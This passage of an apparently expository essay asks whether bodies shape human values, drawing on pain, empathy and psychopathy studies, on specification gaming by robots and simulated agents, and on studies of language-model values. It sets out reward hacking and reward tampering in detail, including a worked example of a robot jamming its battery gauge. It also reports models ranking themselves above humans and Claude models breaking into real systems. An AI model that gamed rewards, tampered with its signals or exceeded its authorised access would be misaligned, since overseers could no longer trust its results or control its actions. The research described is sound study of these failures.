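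In the 2026 study, people's own pain and their empathic distress changed together, which is some evidence for a shared mechanism, even though both changed in the opposite direction to the one expected. But Braunstein and colleagues say that all the placebo studies showing reduced empathy came from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports a related result using hypnosis instead of a pill. However, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, found no effect specific to the part of the body they had treated. If there is a link, it probably depends on the unpleasantness of pain rather than on sensation in a particular part of the body.

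Studies of real painkillers have also had mixed results. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes an experiment in which Dominik Mischkowski and colleagues gave students acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo and then played them blasts of noise. Those on the drug found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would be less unpleasant for others and felt less concern for them. A follow-up found that the drug also reduced people's pleasure in someone else's happiness, so it may blunt feelings in general. Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, gave 127 people the drug or a placebo and found no significant overall difference in empathy, though men on the drug saw less pain in pictures they were shown. Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023), in *A pill as a quick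 solution*, surveyed 940 people and found essentially no relationship between how often they took painkillers and how empathic or helpful they said they were.

Even the positive results may have little to do with values. Someone who has just felt a mild shock has some reason to think the shocks are mild, and may forget to allow for the pill. They would then be underestimating the other person's pain, which is different from caring less about it. The 2022 experiment is the most useful here because it also measured helping. On each of 75 trials, another person would supposedly receive six shocks unless the participant chose to squeeze a handgrip hard, which would spare that person between one and five of them.

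People who had taken the fake painkiller helped less often only when their effort would spare the other person a single shock. When it would spare five, the two groups helped almost equally. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a serious need creates a sense of obligation strong enough to override the pill's effect. When they did help, people who had taken the fake painkiller squeezed very slightly less hard, but their concern for the other person remained largely intact.

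These results are compatible with Danziger's. People who can feel pain probably use their own experience of it to judge quickly what others feel, and misjudge slightly when a pill alters that experience. People who have never felt pain learn to rely on faces, words and deliberate thought. Having more pain doesn't seem to make people more compassionate. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, people with complete spinal injuries scored lower than healthy people on questionnaires about concern for others and taking their perspective, and the researchers think chronic pain made them less inclined to respond helpfully. A spinal injury changes much else in a person's life, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pain.

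### Growing up without touch, sight, limbs or facial movement

*Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, referred to as Kim, who has been unable since birth to feel touch, heat, cold or injury anywhere on the surface of her body. She also has almost no sense of taste and rarely notices sensations from inside her body. In a school cookery class, she held a pizza pan straight from the oven and didn't realise it had burned her until she saw the blisters hours later.

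At 44, Kim had above-average intelligence, a law degree and friends she had kept since high school. She recognised emotions in herself and others, asked the examiners about their own feelings and described having been in love. Many psychologists regard a parent's touch as the basis of a child's first attachment, and baby monkeys that could see and hear other monkeys but not touch them grew up badly disturbed. Kim could see and hear her parents and feel herself being carried, and Mason and colleagues think this was enough for her to experience their love. She is only one person, and the evidence about her concern for others comes from interviews, observation and her family's reports.

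Kim also values her own safety, although injury has never hurt her. She worries that her appendix might burst without her feeling it. Pain is a large part of why most people protect their bodies, but Kim seems to have come to value her safety through what she knows about illness and death. She does feel anxiety, which she describes as racing thoughts and a constant urge to swallow, so her knowledge could still connect with an unpleasant feeling.

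The evidence on blindness gives little support to Diderot. Mason and colleagues cite research in which children born blind or deaf grew up emotionally healthy, and the leading risk factor for emotional and behavioural problems was their parents' negative feelings about the disability. In 2009 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that adults who had been blind from birth used the same brain regions as sighted people to think about what others believe, even when the beliefs came from seeing something. That experiment tested understanding of other minds, and a blind person could understand other minds without being especially humane.

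People can also respond to injuries they could never suffer. *Pain suffering and the self* describes people born without a particular body part who are still distressed by pictures of injury to that part in others. In 2012 Lisa Aziz-Zadeh, who later argued alongside Kadambi that AI needs internal embodiment, scanned the brain of a woman born without arms or legs. When the woman watched people do things she could manage in her own way, the brain regions she used for movement responded. When she watched things she could not do at all, she also used regions involved in working out what other people are thinking. Like Danziger's patients, she seems to have relied on reasoning about others where she lacked bodily experience of her own.

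Some theorists hold that people read an emotion in a face by slightly copying the expression with their own. People with Moebius syndrome can't do this because their faces are paralysed from birth. In 2010 Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto showed photographs of faces to 37 people with the syndrome and 37 without it, and the two groups identified the emotions equally well. Some later studies have found difficulties in people with the syndrome, so facial movement may help a little. As with blindness, the tests measured what people could recognise, not what they cared about.

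### A typical body and little concern for others

Psychopathy is the opposite case. People with it tend to be callous and manipulative and to feel little remorse. Researchers usually diagnose it in prisoners, using a checklist based on interviews and criminal records. People with psychopathy have ordinary limbs and senses, get hungry and can be hurt. Most can also say which acts are morally wrong.

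People with psychopathy seem to differ from others in how they react to someone else's distress. In 1997, James Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 others, and measured how much they sweated, a sign of arousal. The psychopathic prisoners reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but just as much to threatening pictures. In 2013, Jean Decety and colleagues scanned the brains of 121 prisoners as they looked at painful injuries. Those who scored high for psychopathy had a typical response when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but not when they imagined it happening to somebody else.

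In another 2013 experiment, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed 18 psychopathic offenders films of hands caressing or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films were feeling, much of the difference disappeared. The offenders apparently could empathise but seldom did so without being asked, which suggests that empathy was a skill for them rather than a value.

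Psychopathic people lack a bodily response to other people's distress, which an advocate of embodiment could cite as evidence that the body matters. This counts against the view that moral concern is purely intellectual. But psychopathic people's reactions to threat show that their sweat glands and hearts work normally. They lack the connection that makes another person's distress trigger the response. In the simulations, Yoshida and Man had to add that connection by coupling the agents' drives, and an engineer who gave a robot sweat glands would still have to decide what should activate them.

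Many psychopathic prisoners had violent or neglectful childhoods, so they can't show that a good upbringing sometimes fails. Studies of children are more helpful. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) studied more than 3,600 pairs of seven-year-old twins and attributed about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genes, and almost none to the twins' shared home. In an adoption study, Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) found a larger role for upbringing. Adopted toddlers were more likely to be callous if their biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour, but frequent praise and encouragement from their adoptive mothers largely offset this risk.

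The clearest cases are two adults whom Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described in 1999. Both had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old, one in a road accident and the other from a tumour. They grew up in stable, educated families, and their siblings developed normally. As adults they lied and stole without apparent guilt, and the woman neglected her own baby. They also reasoned about moral problems the way young children do, whereas people who suffer similar damage as adults can usually still give the right answers. They seem to have needed the damaged region to learn from a good upbringing.

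Robot builders are interested in a claim about sensors, limbs and needs, and the two patients had all of these. Someone could still describe the patients' bodies as unusual, since the brain is part of the body.

Psychopathy is also a human condition, so a robot that resembled a psychopath would be more like some people than a robot that cared only about standing on blue tiles, but it would be considerably more dangerous to live with.

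### Disgust, clean hands and smiling

Some psychologists have claimed that passing bodily sensations influence moral judgment. In a 2008 experiment by Simone Schnall, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, people judged wrongdoing more harshly when there was a foul smell nearby, at least if they usually paid attention to their own bodies. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 students a bitter, sweet or neutral drink, and those who had the bitter one condemned wrongdoing more severely. If such effects were large, a machine that could not feel sick would lack an important influence on human moral judgment.

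Findings that disgust makes people's moral judgments harsher have not held up well. Eleven laboratories repeated the bitter-drink experiment with a total of 1,137 people, and their combined results, which Eric Ghelfi and colleagues published in 2020, were consistent with no effect. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of disgust in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which would mean that about 54% of disgusted people judged more harshly than the average person who wasn't disgusted. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, their estimate fell to −0.01. Tastes and smells had stronger effects than other sources of disgust in their analysis, but the later bitter-drink replications count against that exception.

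Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that people judged wrongdoing less severely after unscrambling sentences about cleanliness, or after washing their hands. Each experiment had only about 40 students. In 2014 David Johnson and colleagues repeated the two experiments with 208 and 126 people and found effects very close to zero. Schnall replied that so many of the new participants had chosen the harshest ratings that a difference would have been hard to see. Johnson and colleagues reanalysed their data to allow for this and still found no effect.

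The evidence that facial movements affect feelings is somewhat stronger. In the original 1988 experiment, people made to smile by holding a pen in their mouth rated cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale. Seventeen laboratories repeated it in 2016 with 1,894 people and found a difference of 0.03 points. But in 2022 a collaboration led by Nicholas Coles tested 3,878 people in 19 countries and found that those who copied a smiling face, or moved their own face into a smile, felt slightly happier. The pen again had no clear effect. None of these experiments measured moral values, which are very different from mood.

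The failed replications count only against the idea that temporary bodily states change moral judgments. Lasting features of the body could still shape values over a lifetime or over evolution. Haidt's account of purity as a defence against disease, for example, doesn't require a bitter drink to make a student judge shoplifting more harshly.

### One missing experience at a time

These cases suggest that no single one of pain, touch, sight, limbs or facial expression is necessary for ordinary concern about others, although the evidence is much stronger for recognising other people's feelings than for making sacrifices for them. People may still need some kind of unpleasant bodily experience to have human values. Danziger's patients could be hungry or frightened, and even Kim had anxiety. Nobody in these studies lacked every bodily need and feeling, and such a person probably couldn't survive.

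All of them also had human ancestors, and most had a family who looked after them. Kim's parents fought for her care when doctors gave her poor prospects, and she was born ready to respond to faces and voices. Those inherited reactions and that upbringing may explain why somebody like her develops ordinary human concern without an ordinary human body. No human being has the body without the inherited reactions, so studies of people can't show what effect the body would have alone.

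## Robots and simulated bodies that exploit their physics for reward

Robots and simulated creatures have no inherited reactions. Their designers supply the reward function separately from the body, so these machines show fairly directly what sensors and limbs contribute on their own. Often, the body makes reward exploitation possible, which means scoring well on the reward function in a way its designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports about 60 examples, including several in machines with bodies.

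### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, an experiment described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). A program scored each creature on its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, then bred from the fastest. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like wriggling. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to get further.

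If a straight pole 10 metres tall tips over without its foot slipping, its middle moves 5 metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of 0.5 metres per second without any walking. A pole twice as tall scores twice as high. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Peter Krcah later bred simulated creatures to jump and ran into two loopholes in the scoring. When the score was the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, some creatures became towers. Krcah then scored how high the block that started lowest rose off the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole, kicked the foot of the pole upwards and toppled head first, which raised their score nearly tenfold without jumping.

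Selection, rather than learning, produced these exploits by keeping the creatures that scored well. Because selection could change their bodies, the easiest way to score was to grow a different body. Most robots that learn have a fixed body and can change only how they use it.

The falling towers also obeyed the laws of physics. Other creatures relied on errors in Sims's simulator, which calculated motion one time step at a time by a simple method that became inaccurate for fast movements. Some swimmers twitched small body parts so quickly that these errors built up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such bugs still matter outside simulators, because they come from a designer's false assumptions, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. That is a good reason to take the bugs seriously as a safety problem, but the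 falling towers are better evidence about embodiment, since a body made of real matter could fall in the same way.

### Walking on elbows

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), by Antoine Cully and colleagues, describes a method for keeping a six-legged robot walking after it is damaged. A program first searches a simulation for many different ways to walk. After losing a leg, the physical robot tries promising ones until it finds one that works, usually in fewer than ten attempts.

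To get variety, the program grouped gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, then looked for the fastest gait in each group. One group required all six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the simulated robot did it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. The flip didn't count against it because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second.

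Lehman and colleagues class walking on elbows as a valid solution rather than cheating, which seems right, since the researchers had asked for fast walking without feet. The robot's body could do this in more ways than they had imagined. Having those extra options helps a robot that has broken a leg, but it is harmful when researchers ask for the wrong thing.

### The upturned brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. An arm that starts by moving at random almost never stacks a brick, so it learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone. They added smaller rewards for partial progress. At each step the arm earned 0.125 if its fingers were around the brick, 0.25 if the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, or 1 if the bricks were stacked.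 Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

The 3 cm rule was a test for grasping, since a brick normally rises that far only if the arm is holding it. In one version, the program mistakenly measured the height from the brick's underside, so the arm turned the brick over and collected the grasping reward. Krakovna and colleagues originally described a reward for the height of the underside, which suggests that higher was better. In the LessWrong discussion of *Specification gaming*, the team clarified that the reward was a fixed bonus for passing 3 cm, so the arm had nothing to gain by stacking the upturned brick on the other one.

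Suppose the arm can flip the brick in 20 steps. The other 130 steps then earn

$$130 \times 0.25 = 32.5$$

If stacking takes 60 steps, a successful stack earns 1 for each of the remaining 90 steps, or 90 in total, so flipping earns far less than the arm could. But early in training, the arm usually fails when it tries to stack. If we ignore the small rewards along the way, an arm that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $90p$ on average, which beats flipping only when $p$ is above 0.36. An arm that succeeds once in twenty tries earns an average of 4.5, so training reinforces flipping.

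Popov and colleagues considered the arm a reliable stacker if its total score was above 100. Flipping can't earn more than 37.5, so in this case the exploit showed up as a poor score. When the simulated arm was trained without the mistake, it stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials with the same body.

### The hand in front of the camera

Designers can avoid writing a reward function by letting people judge the results. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and asked which was better. A program inferred a reward function from their choices and trained the agent on it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this method taught a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, and the backflip was more graceful than one trained with a reward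 function that took the researchers two hours to write.

The same method failed with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so it only looked as if it was grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

Training strengthened whatever looked like a grasp from the camera's one angle, so the hand could mislead its judges without knowing it had any. A chatbot can also please a judge without doing its task, but having a body gave this agent another way to look successful, by putting its hand in front of the camera.

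### Riding boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Neither team earned points for touching the boxes and ramps around them.

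After about 25 million games of simulated hide-and-seek, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let the spherical agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground, and a box they were gripping moved with them. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

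Box riding exploited the physics but not the reward, because the seekers did find the hiders. Much of the play looked human. The agents used tools and built forts, and teams of three hiders locked 36% more boxes than a hider working alone. Baker and colleagues fairly describe these as human-relevant skills. But the training rewarded the agents based only on whether seekers could see hiders, and a child playing hide-and-seek cares about much more than that, such as being found in the end.

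### Recent robots

Researchers still find similar behaviour in much more capable systems. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall to walk, and describes several exploits. When told to stand still, the humanoid crept forwards. Its reward for matching a commanded speed of zero was

$$e^{-v^2/0.5^2}$$

where $v$ is its actual speed in metres per second. Standing still earned 1 and drifting at 0.2 metres per second earned 0.85. The curve is nearly flat close to zero, so even a slight gain in balance from stepping forwards was worth more than the loss. Adding a penalty in direct proportion to speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

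The humanoid also passed a test for lifting one leg while keeping both feet on the ground. Bora's program made the exercise harder whenever the average error across joints was below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, about 1.03 radians. But if a joint is that far out for 30% of the movement, it adds only

$$\frac{1.03 \times 0.3}{10} \approx 0.03$$

radians to an average over ten joints. The movement was also impossible as first designed, because the humanoid's weight would have been 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot. A robot that tried it faithfully would have fallen over.

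In another version, Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist. The humanoid then walked with its waist turned 45 degrees, the joint's limit, at every step. It earned more reward than a corrected version (27.4 versus 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% versus 5.3%), so nothing in the training record looked wrong. A person who walked like that would soon be sore. The robot's roughly human shape did not give it a human posture, let alone human aims.

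Designers commonly get a natural-looking walk by specifying it in the reward. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20 terms, for things like posture and foot placement. Its own method uses far fewer, so designers may be coming to need fewer terms.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest recent case on a physical robot in *CriticHack*. They trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a vision model that scores a robot's work from camera images. They then ran the policies on a real Franka arm. Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials and a different drawer in 8.3%. Afterwards, it opened the middle drawer in 17.5% and a different one in 24.2%. Policies trained on the simulator's own record of whether the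 task was complete opened the middle drawer in 20.0% and a different one in 10.0%.

An engineer who checked only the success rate would have been pleased. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that also penalises a policy for moving too far from where it started. The best policy then makes each outcome's share of attempts proportional to

$$p_0\,e^{r/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the outcome's share before training, $r$ is its score, and a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. Suppose a robot opens the right drawer 10% of the time, for a score of 0.6, and the wrong one 10% of the time, for 0.5. In the other 80% it fumbles and scores 0.1. With $\beta = 0.25$, training raises the right drawer to about 36% and the wrong one to 24%, while fumbling falls to 39%. The right drawer always scores higher, but opening the wrong one looks so much better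 than fumbling that both become more common. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers edited the images to put back any object the instruction hadn't mentioned before Robometer scored them.

The cases differ in how much they say about real bodies:

| Behaviour | How it arose | Where it happened | Could a real body do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling instead of walking | Evolution of body and control | Simulation | Yes |
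| Twitching through water | Evolution of body and control | Simulation | No |
| Walking on elbows | Evolution of gaits for one body | Simulation | Probably |
| Flipping the brick | Learning | Simulation | Yes |
| Blocking the camera's view | Learning | Simulation | Yes |
| Riding boxes | Learning | Simulation | No |
| Walking with a twisted waist | Learning | Simulation | Probably |
| Opening the wrong drawer | Learning | Simulation, then hardware | Yes, and one did |

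Few published cases involve physical robots, and even the Franka arm learned its habit in simulation. This doesn't mean that real robots are less prone to exploits. According to *STRIDE* (2026), engineers usually train walking robots in thousands of parallel simulations because every fall by a real one requires a reset and causes wear. They can therefore catch many exploits before a physical robot carries them out.

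A search can also exploit quirks of physical hardware. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it performed worse when Thompson switched off components that weren't connected to its main part. Lehman and colleagues chose their examples because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often this happens.

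### Bodies that learn faster

All these cases leave open whether a different body would have led to different aims. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) varied bodies on a large scale in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, starting with 576 simulated creatures, each with a round head and up to ten limbs. Every creature learned to move from scratch. The program then repeatedly picked four creatures and added a copy of the one that had got furthest, slightly altering the copy's body. The copy inherited none of its parent's learning. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies.

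On flat or hilly ground, the reward at each step was

$$r = v - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is forward speed and $a$ is the set of commands to the motors. The second term is a very weak penalty for effort. Researchers often adjust a reward to suit a particular body, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't do that for thousands of bodies, so they used one simple rule for all of them.

Within about ten generations, the best bodies reached a given score in half the time. In one lineage, the eighth generation matched the first generation's final score in a fifth of the time. Bodies that had evolved on hilly ground while pushing a box also did better at most of eight new tasks, though each creature again learned from scratch. Surya Ganguli, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *How Bodies Get Smarts* (2021) that learning could be "sped up just by changing your morphology". *Gait-learning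 with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) found a similar effect in robots learning to walk, whose bodies became large and lopsided with a few long limbs.

This is strong evidence that the body affects what an agent can easily learn, but it can't show that the body affects what an agent wants, because the researchers held the reward fixed and measured only each creature's score. The bodies did become more energy-efficient, although the contests counted only forward progress. That efficiency was a property of the creatures' build, and nobody tested whether they would give up speed to save energy, so it doesn't show that they valued saving energy.

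The researchers also had to add a rule that ended an attempt when a creature's head dropped below half its original height. Without it, almost all the creatures immediately fell down and moved like snakes, so the variety of gaits depended on what the researchers counted as failure.

### Bodies that cannot be hurt

These cases show that sensors and limbs are not sufficient for human-like values. They are weaker evidence against people like Man and Damasio, who want machines with vulnerable bodies. The tower-shaped creature felt no impact when it fell, and the next trial began with an undamaged creature. The hide-and-seek agents could not starve while they waited in their shelters. All these agents had external but not internal embodiment, so the cases don't test whether bodily needs would have changed their aims.

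Lasting consequences would remove some of the exploits. If Sims had scored the 10-metre pole over 100 seconds instead of ten, its average speed would have dropped to 0.05 metres per second, and a creature that walked at 0.3 would have beaten it. If a humanoid's waist wore out and the wear reduced its later reward, training would favour straightening up. Real robots do wear out, but training doesn't discourage damage that has no effect on the reward.

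But the walker that replaced the pole would still have only one aim, to cover ground. A long life and a fragile body would make it careful about how it did so, much as the paperclip factory had to be careful with its suppliers. They would give it a new aim only if its designers also penalized damage in its reward function.

### Changing the gauge instead of the battery

Agents may also be able to exploit rewards based on needs. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward when its drive falls, and it can sense that drive only through some kind of gauge. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any reward has a physical form, such as a file on a computer or a preference in someone's head. An agent acting in the real world might alter this physical form instead of doing the task, which they call reward tampering.

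Suppose a robot's drive is 100 minus the reading on its battery gauge, and it earns points by reducing that drive. When the gauge reads 30, an hour at the charger earns 70 points. Jamming the gauge at 100 earns the same 70 immediately, and since later rewards count for less, it scores higher. The battery then runs down while the gauge still reads 100, and the robot stops without registering a loss.

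If the robot also earned 10 points per delivery, it would have a reason to keep its battery charged, because if it stopped for good it would lose the points from all future deliveries. Training also might not make the robot care about the reading, because a reward function is not the same thing as a value. A robot that has charged itself a thousand times and never touched its gauge may have learned to like chargers instead. Researchers could test this by letting it reach the gauge. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents had no way to do so, so their experiments can't answer the question.

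Careless design could create another loophole without any tampering. The homeostatic formula discourages deliberate starvation only because it penalises a rise in drive. Suppose a designer thinks punishing hunger is unkind and deletes the negative rewards. An agent that lets its drive rise from 1 to 4 now loses nothing, and earns 3 when eating brings its drive back to 1. It therefore earns the most by repeatedly starving itself and then eating. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem in a boat-racing game. The boat earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same ones and never finished the race.

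Homeostatic coupling, which counts another agent's need as part of one's own drive, would add a measurement of someone else's state. A care robot might estimate a patient's pain from her face and how often she pressed the call button. It could then lower its drive by treating the pain or by moving the button out of reach. The hand in front of the camera did something much like this.

### Drugs and contraception

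People are the obvious precedent for an agent that learns to satisfy the signal of a need instead of the need itself. Heroin is a fairly good parallel to tampering with that signal, because it acts on the brain's systems for relief and pleasure and can make someone feel fine while their health gets worse. Artificial sweetener is a milder example, since it tastes like sugar but doesn't provide the energy.

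But most people who could take heroin choose not to, and many who are addicted badly want to stop. They care about their children, their work or their health, not just about how they feel. This would be hard to explain if they valued only maximising an internal signal. A robot that needs to recharge might likewise come to value a charged battery over a high reading on its battery sensor, though people also avoid heroin in large part because of laws, warnings and having seen what it does to others.

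Contraception is a poorer parallel because it doesn't falsify any gauge. People who use it get the pleasure and closeness they wanted, but not children, which are what made sexual desire useful to their ancestors. That is closer to the arm that collected a grasping reward without grasping, with natural selection in the designer's place. But the arm failed to do what Popov and colleagues intended, whereas natural selection has no purposes, and a couple who don't want a baby have made no mistake.

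Contraception illustrates how far an agent's aims can move from whatever shaped them, even when the agent has a vulnerable body, bodily needs and a human upbringing. If engineers give a robot hunger so that it will look after itself, it could learn to want something else that used to come with being fed.

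## Language models as a comparison without bodies

Researchers can use robots and simulated creatures to test whether a body is sufficient for human-like values, and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help test whether one is necessary. Language models have no limbs, never go hungry and can't be injured. If they have human-like values anyway, an agent doesn't need a body of its own to acquire them.

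Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, mostly written by people, which gives the model a kind of second-hand experience of human life. They then train it further on judgments about which of its answers are better. This second stage works like a reward function, so it does some of what inherited reactions do for a child.

### The values models express

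In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in February 2025. They selected 308,210 conversations in which the answers depended more on judgment than on facts, and used Claude to list the values in each. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appeared to influence an answer.

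This produced a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). The list also included equivalents of the ten basic human values proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, power and pleasure. Claude strongly resisted what a user wanted in only 3% of conversations, usually when the request seemed to break Anthropic's rules.

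These are recognisably human values, but mostly those of a good employee. People at work also tend to be helpful and professional, which reveals little about what they care about at home. The conversations rarely required Claude to give anything up for a value, so they can't show which values it would protect. The models in the study are also several generations old.

### How well their preferences fit together

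An agent with values should make choices consistent with one another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, swapping the order of the options in case a model tended to pick the first.

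They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1% of the time. Larger models also had firmer preferences.

Some of these preferences were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued themselves above humans. The models can't have learned this from hunger or pain, but they may have learned it from human writers, who generally value their own lives, or from stories about machines that do. A model without a body can apparently express a preference that resembles a human one but conflicts with human interests.

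A model could rank imaginary events consistently without acting on the ranking. Models that express humane values can still act recklessly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports that in 2026 cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems after discounting evidence that the systems were real.

### Comparing models with people

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. They put 150,000 questions to each model and converted all the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They then measured the distance between each model's scores and each country's. The square of this distance is

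$$W^2 = \lVert \mu_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{country}} \rVert^2 + S$$

where each $\mu$ is a set of average scores and $S$ reflects differences in how the scores vary around those averages.

The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in the averages. The models clustered near or beyond the edge of the human range. Many were closest to a group of about a tenth of the human respondents, who put unusual weight on excitement, power and independence.

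The answers of about half of the 21 models the researchers examined in detail also varied less than those of the people of any country. That comparison is less informative, because one person's answers over many interviews would also vary less than the answers of many different people. A fairer test would compare each model's variation with that of one person who answered many times.

Zhang and colleagues think the models cluster because developers train them to be stable, controllable tools. If so, the gap doesn't come from the lack of a body. Their data can't show whether they're right, because none of the 106 models had a body.

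Models may also express standard values more openly than people do. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared morals that people and models drew from stories. GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the models' as expressing none of Schwartz's values. Gemini's figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The two labellers differed greatly on the human morals, but both found none of these values less often in the models' morals. A machine could therefore seem unlike people partly because its answers are more conventional.

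### Concepts that depend on the senses

A person who cares about cruelty needs some concept of cruelty. Some cognitive scientists think such concepts depend on what a person has sensed, felt and done. If they are right, a model without a body might use the same moral words as people but with different meanings.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with 4,442 words. People had already rated each word on features such as how exciting it was, or how much they experienced the thing by smelling it or by moving their legs. Four models rated the same words. For each model and feature, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's would. The table shows how often they found no evidence of a weaker match.

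| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory, such as excitement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory, such as smell | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor, such as leg movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports how closely the models' ratings matched human ratings on each feature. For leg movement, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. For valence, or how good or bad something is, it was above 0.9 for both. Valence is the feature closest to values, but the high correlations show only that the models can reproduce human judgments of what is good, which is different from having human values.

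GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, and its ratings of how much people experience things by sight were much closer to human ratings than GPT-3.5's were (0.76 against 0.27). Xu and colleagues think the images helped. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and Gemini, which also learned from images, didn't match people on any sensory feature by the standard in the table.

Newer models give more reason to doubt that adding vision is enough. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to rate words on 14 features, the best model had an average correlation of 0.76 with people, compared with about 0.87 between two groups of people. Agreement was still weakest on sensory features. In each of two pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models, the version that could process images did worse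 than the one that couldn't (0.52 against 0.70, and 0.46 against 0.51), though the versions may differ in other parts of their training.

The gap was much larger when the models answered freely. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four things that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into types and compared the mix of types that models and people gave for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.38, while the researchers estimate that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Feelings and other inner states made up 32.5% of people's answers but only 15.9% of those from one Qwen model, and that model relied more on associated words.

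Part of this gap seems to come from developers' later training. Two models were somewhat more human-like before that training than after it (0.41 against 0.37, and 0.45 against 0.36). The researchers had to give the earlier versions extra examples, which may have influenced their answers, but they gave the later versions the same examples.

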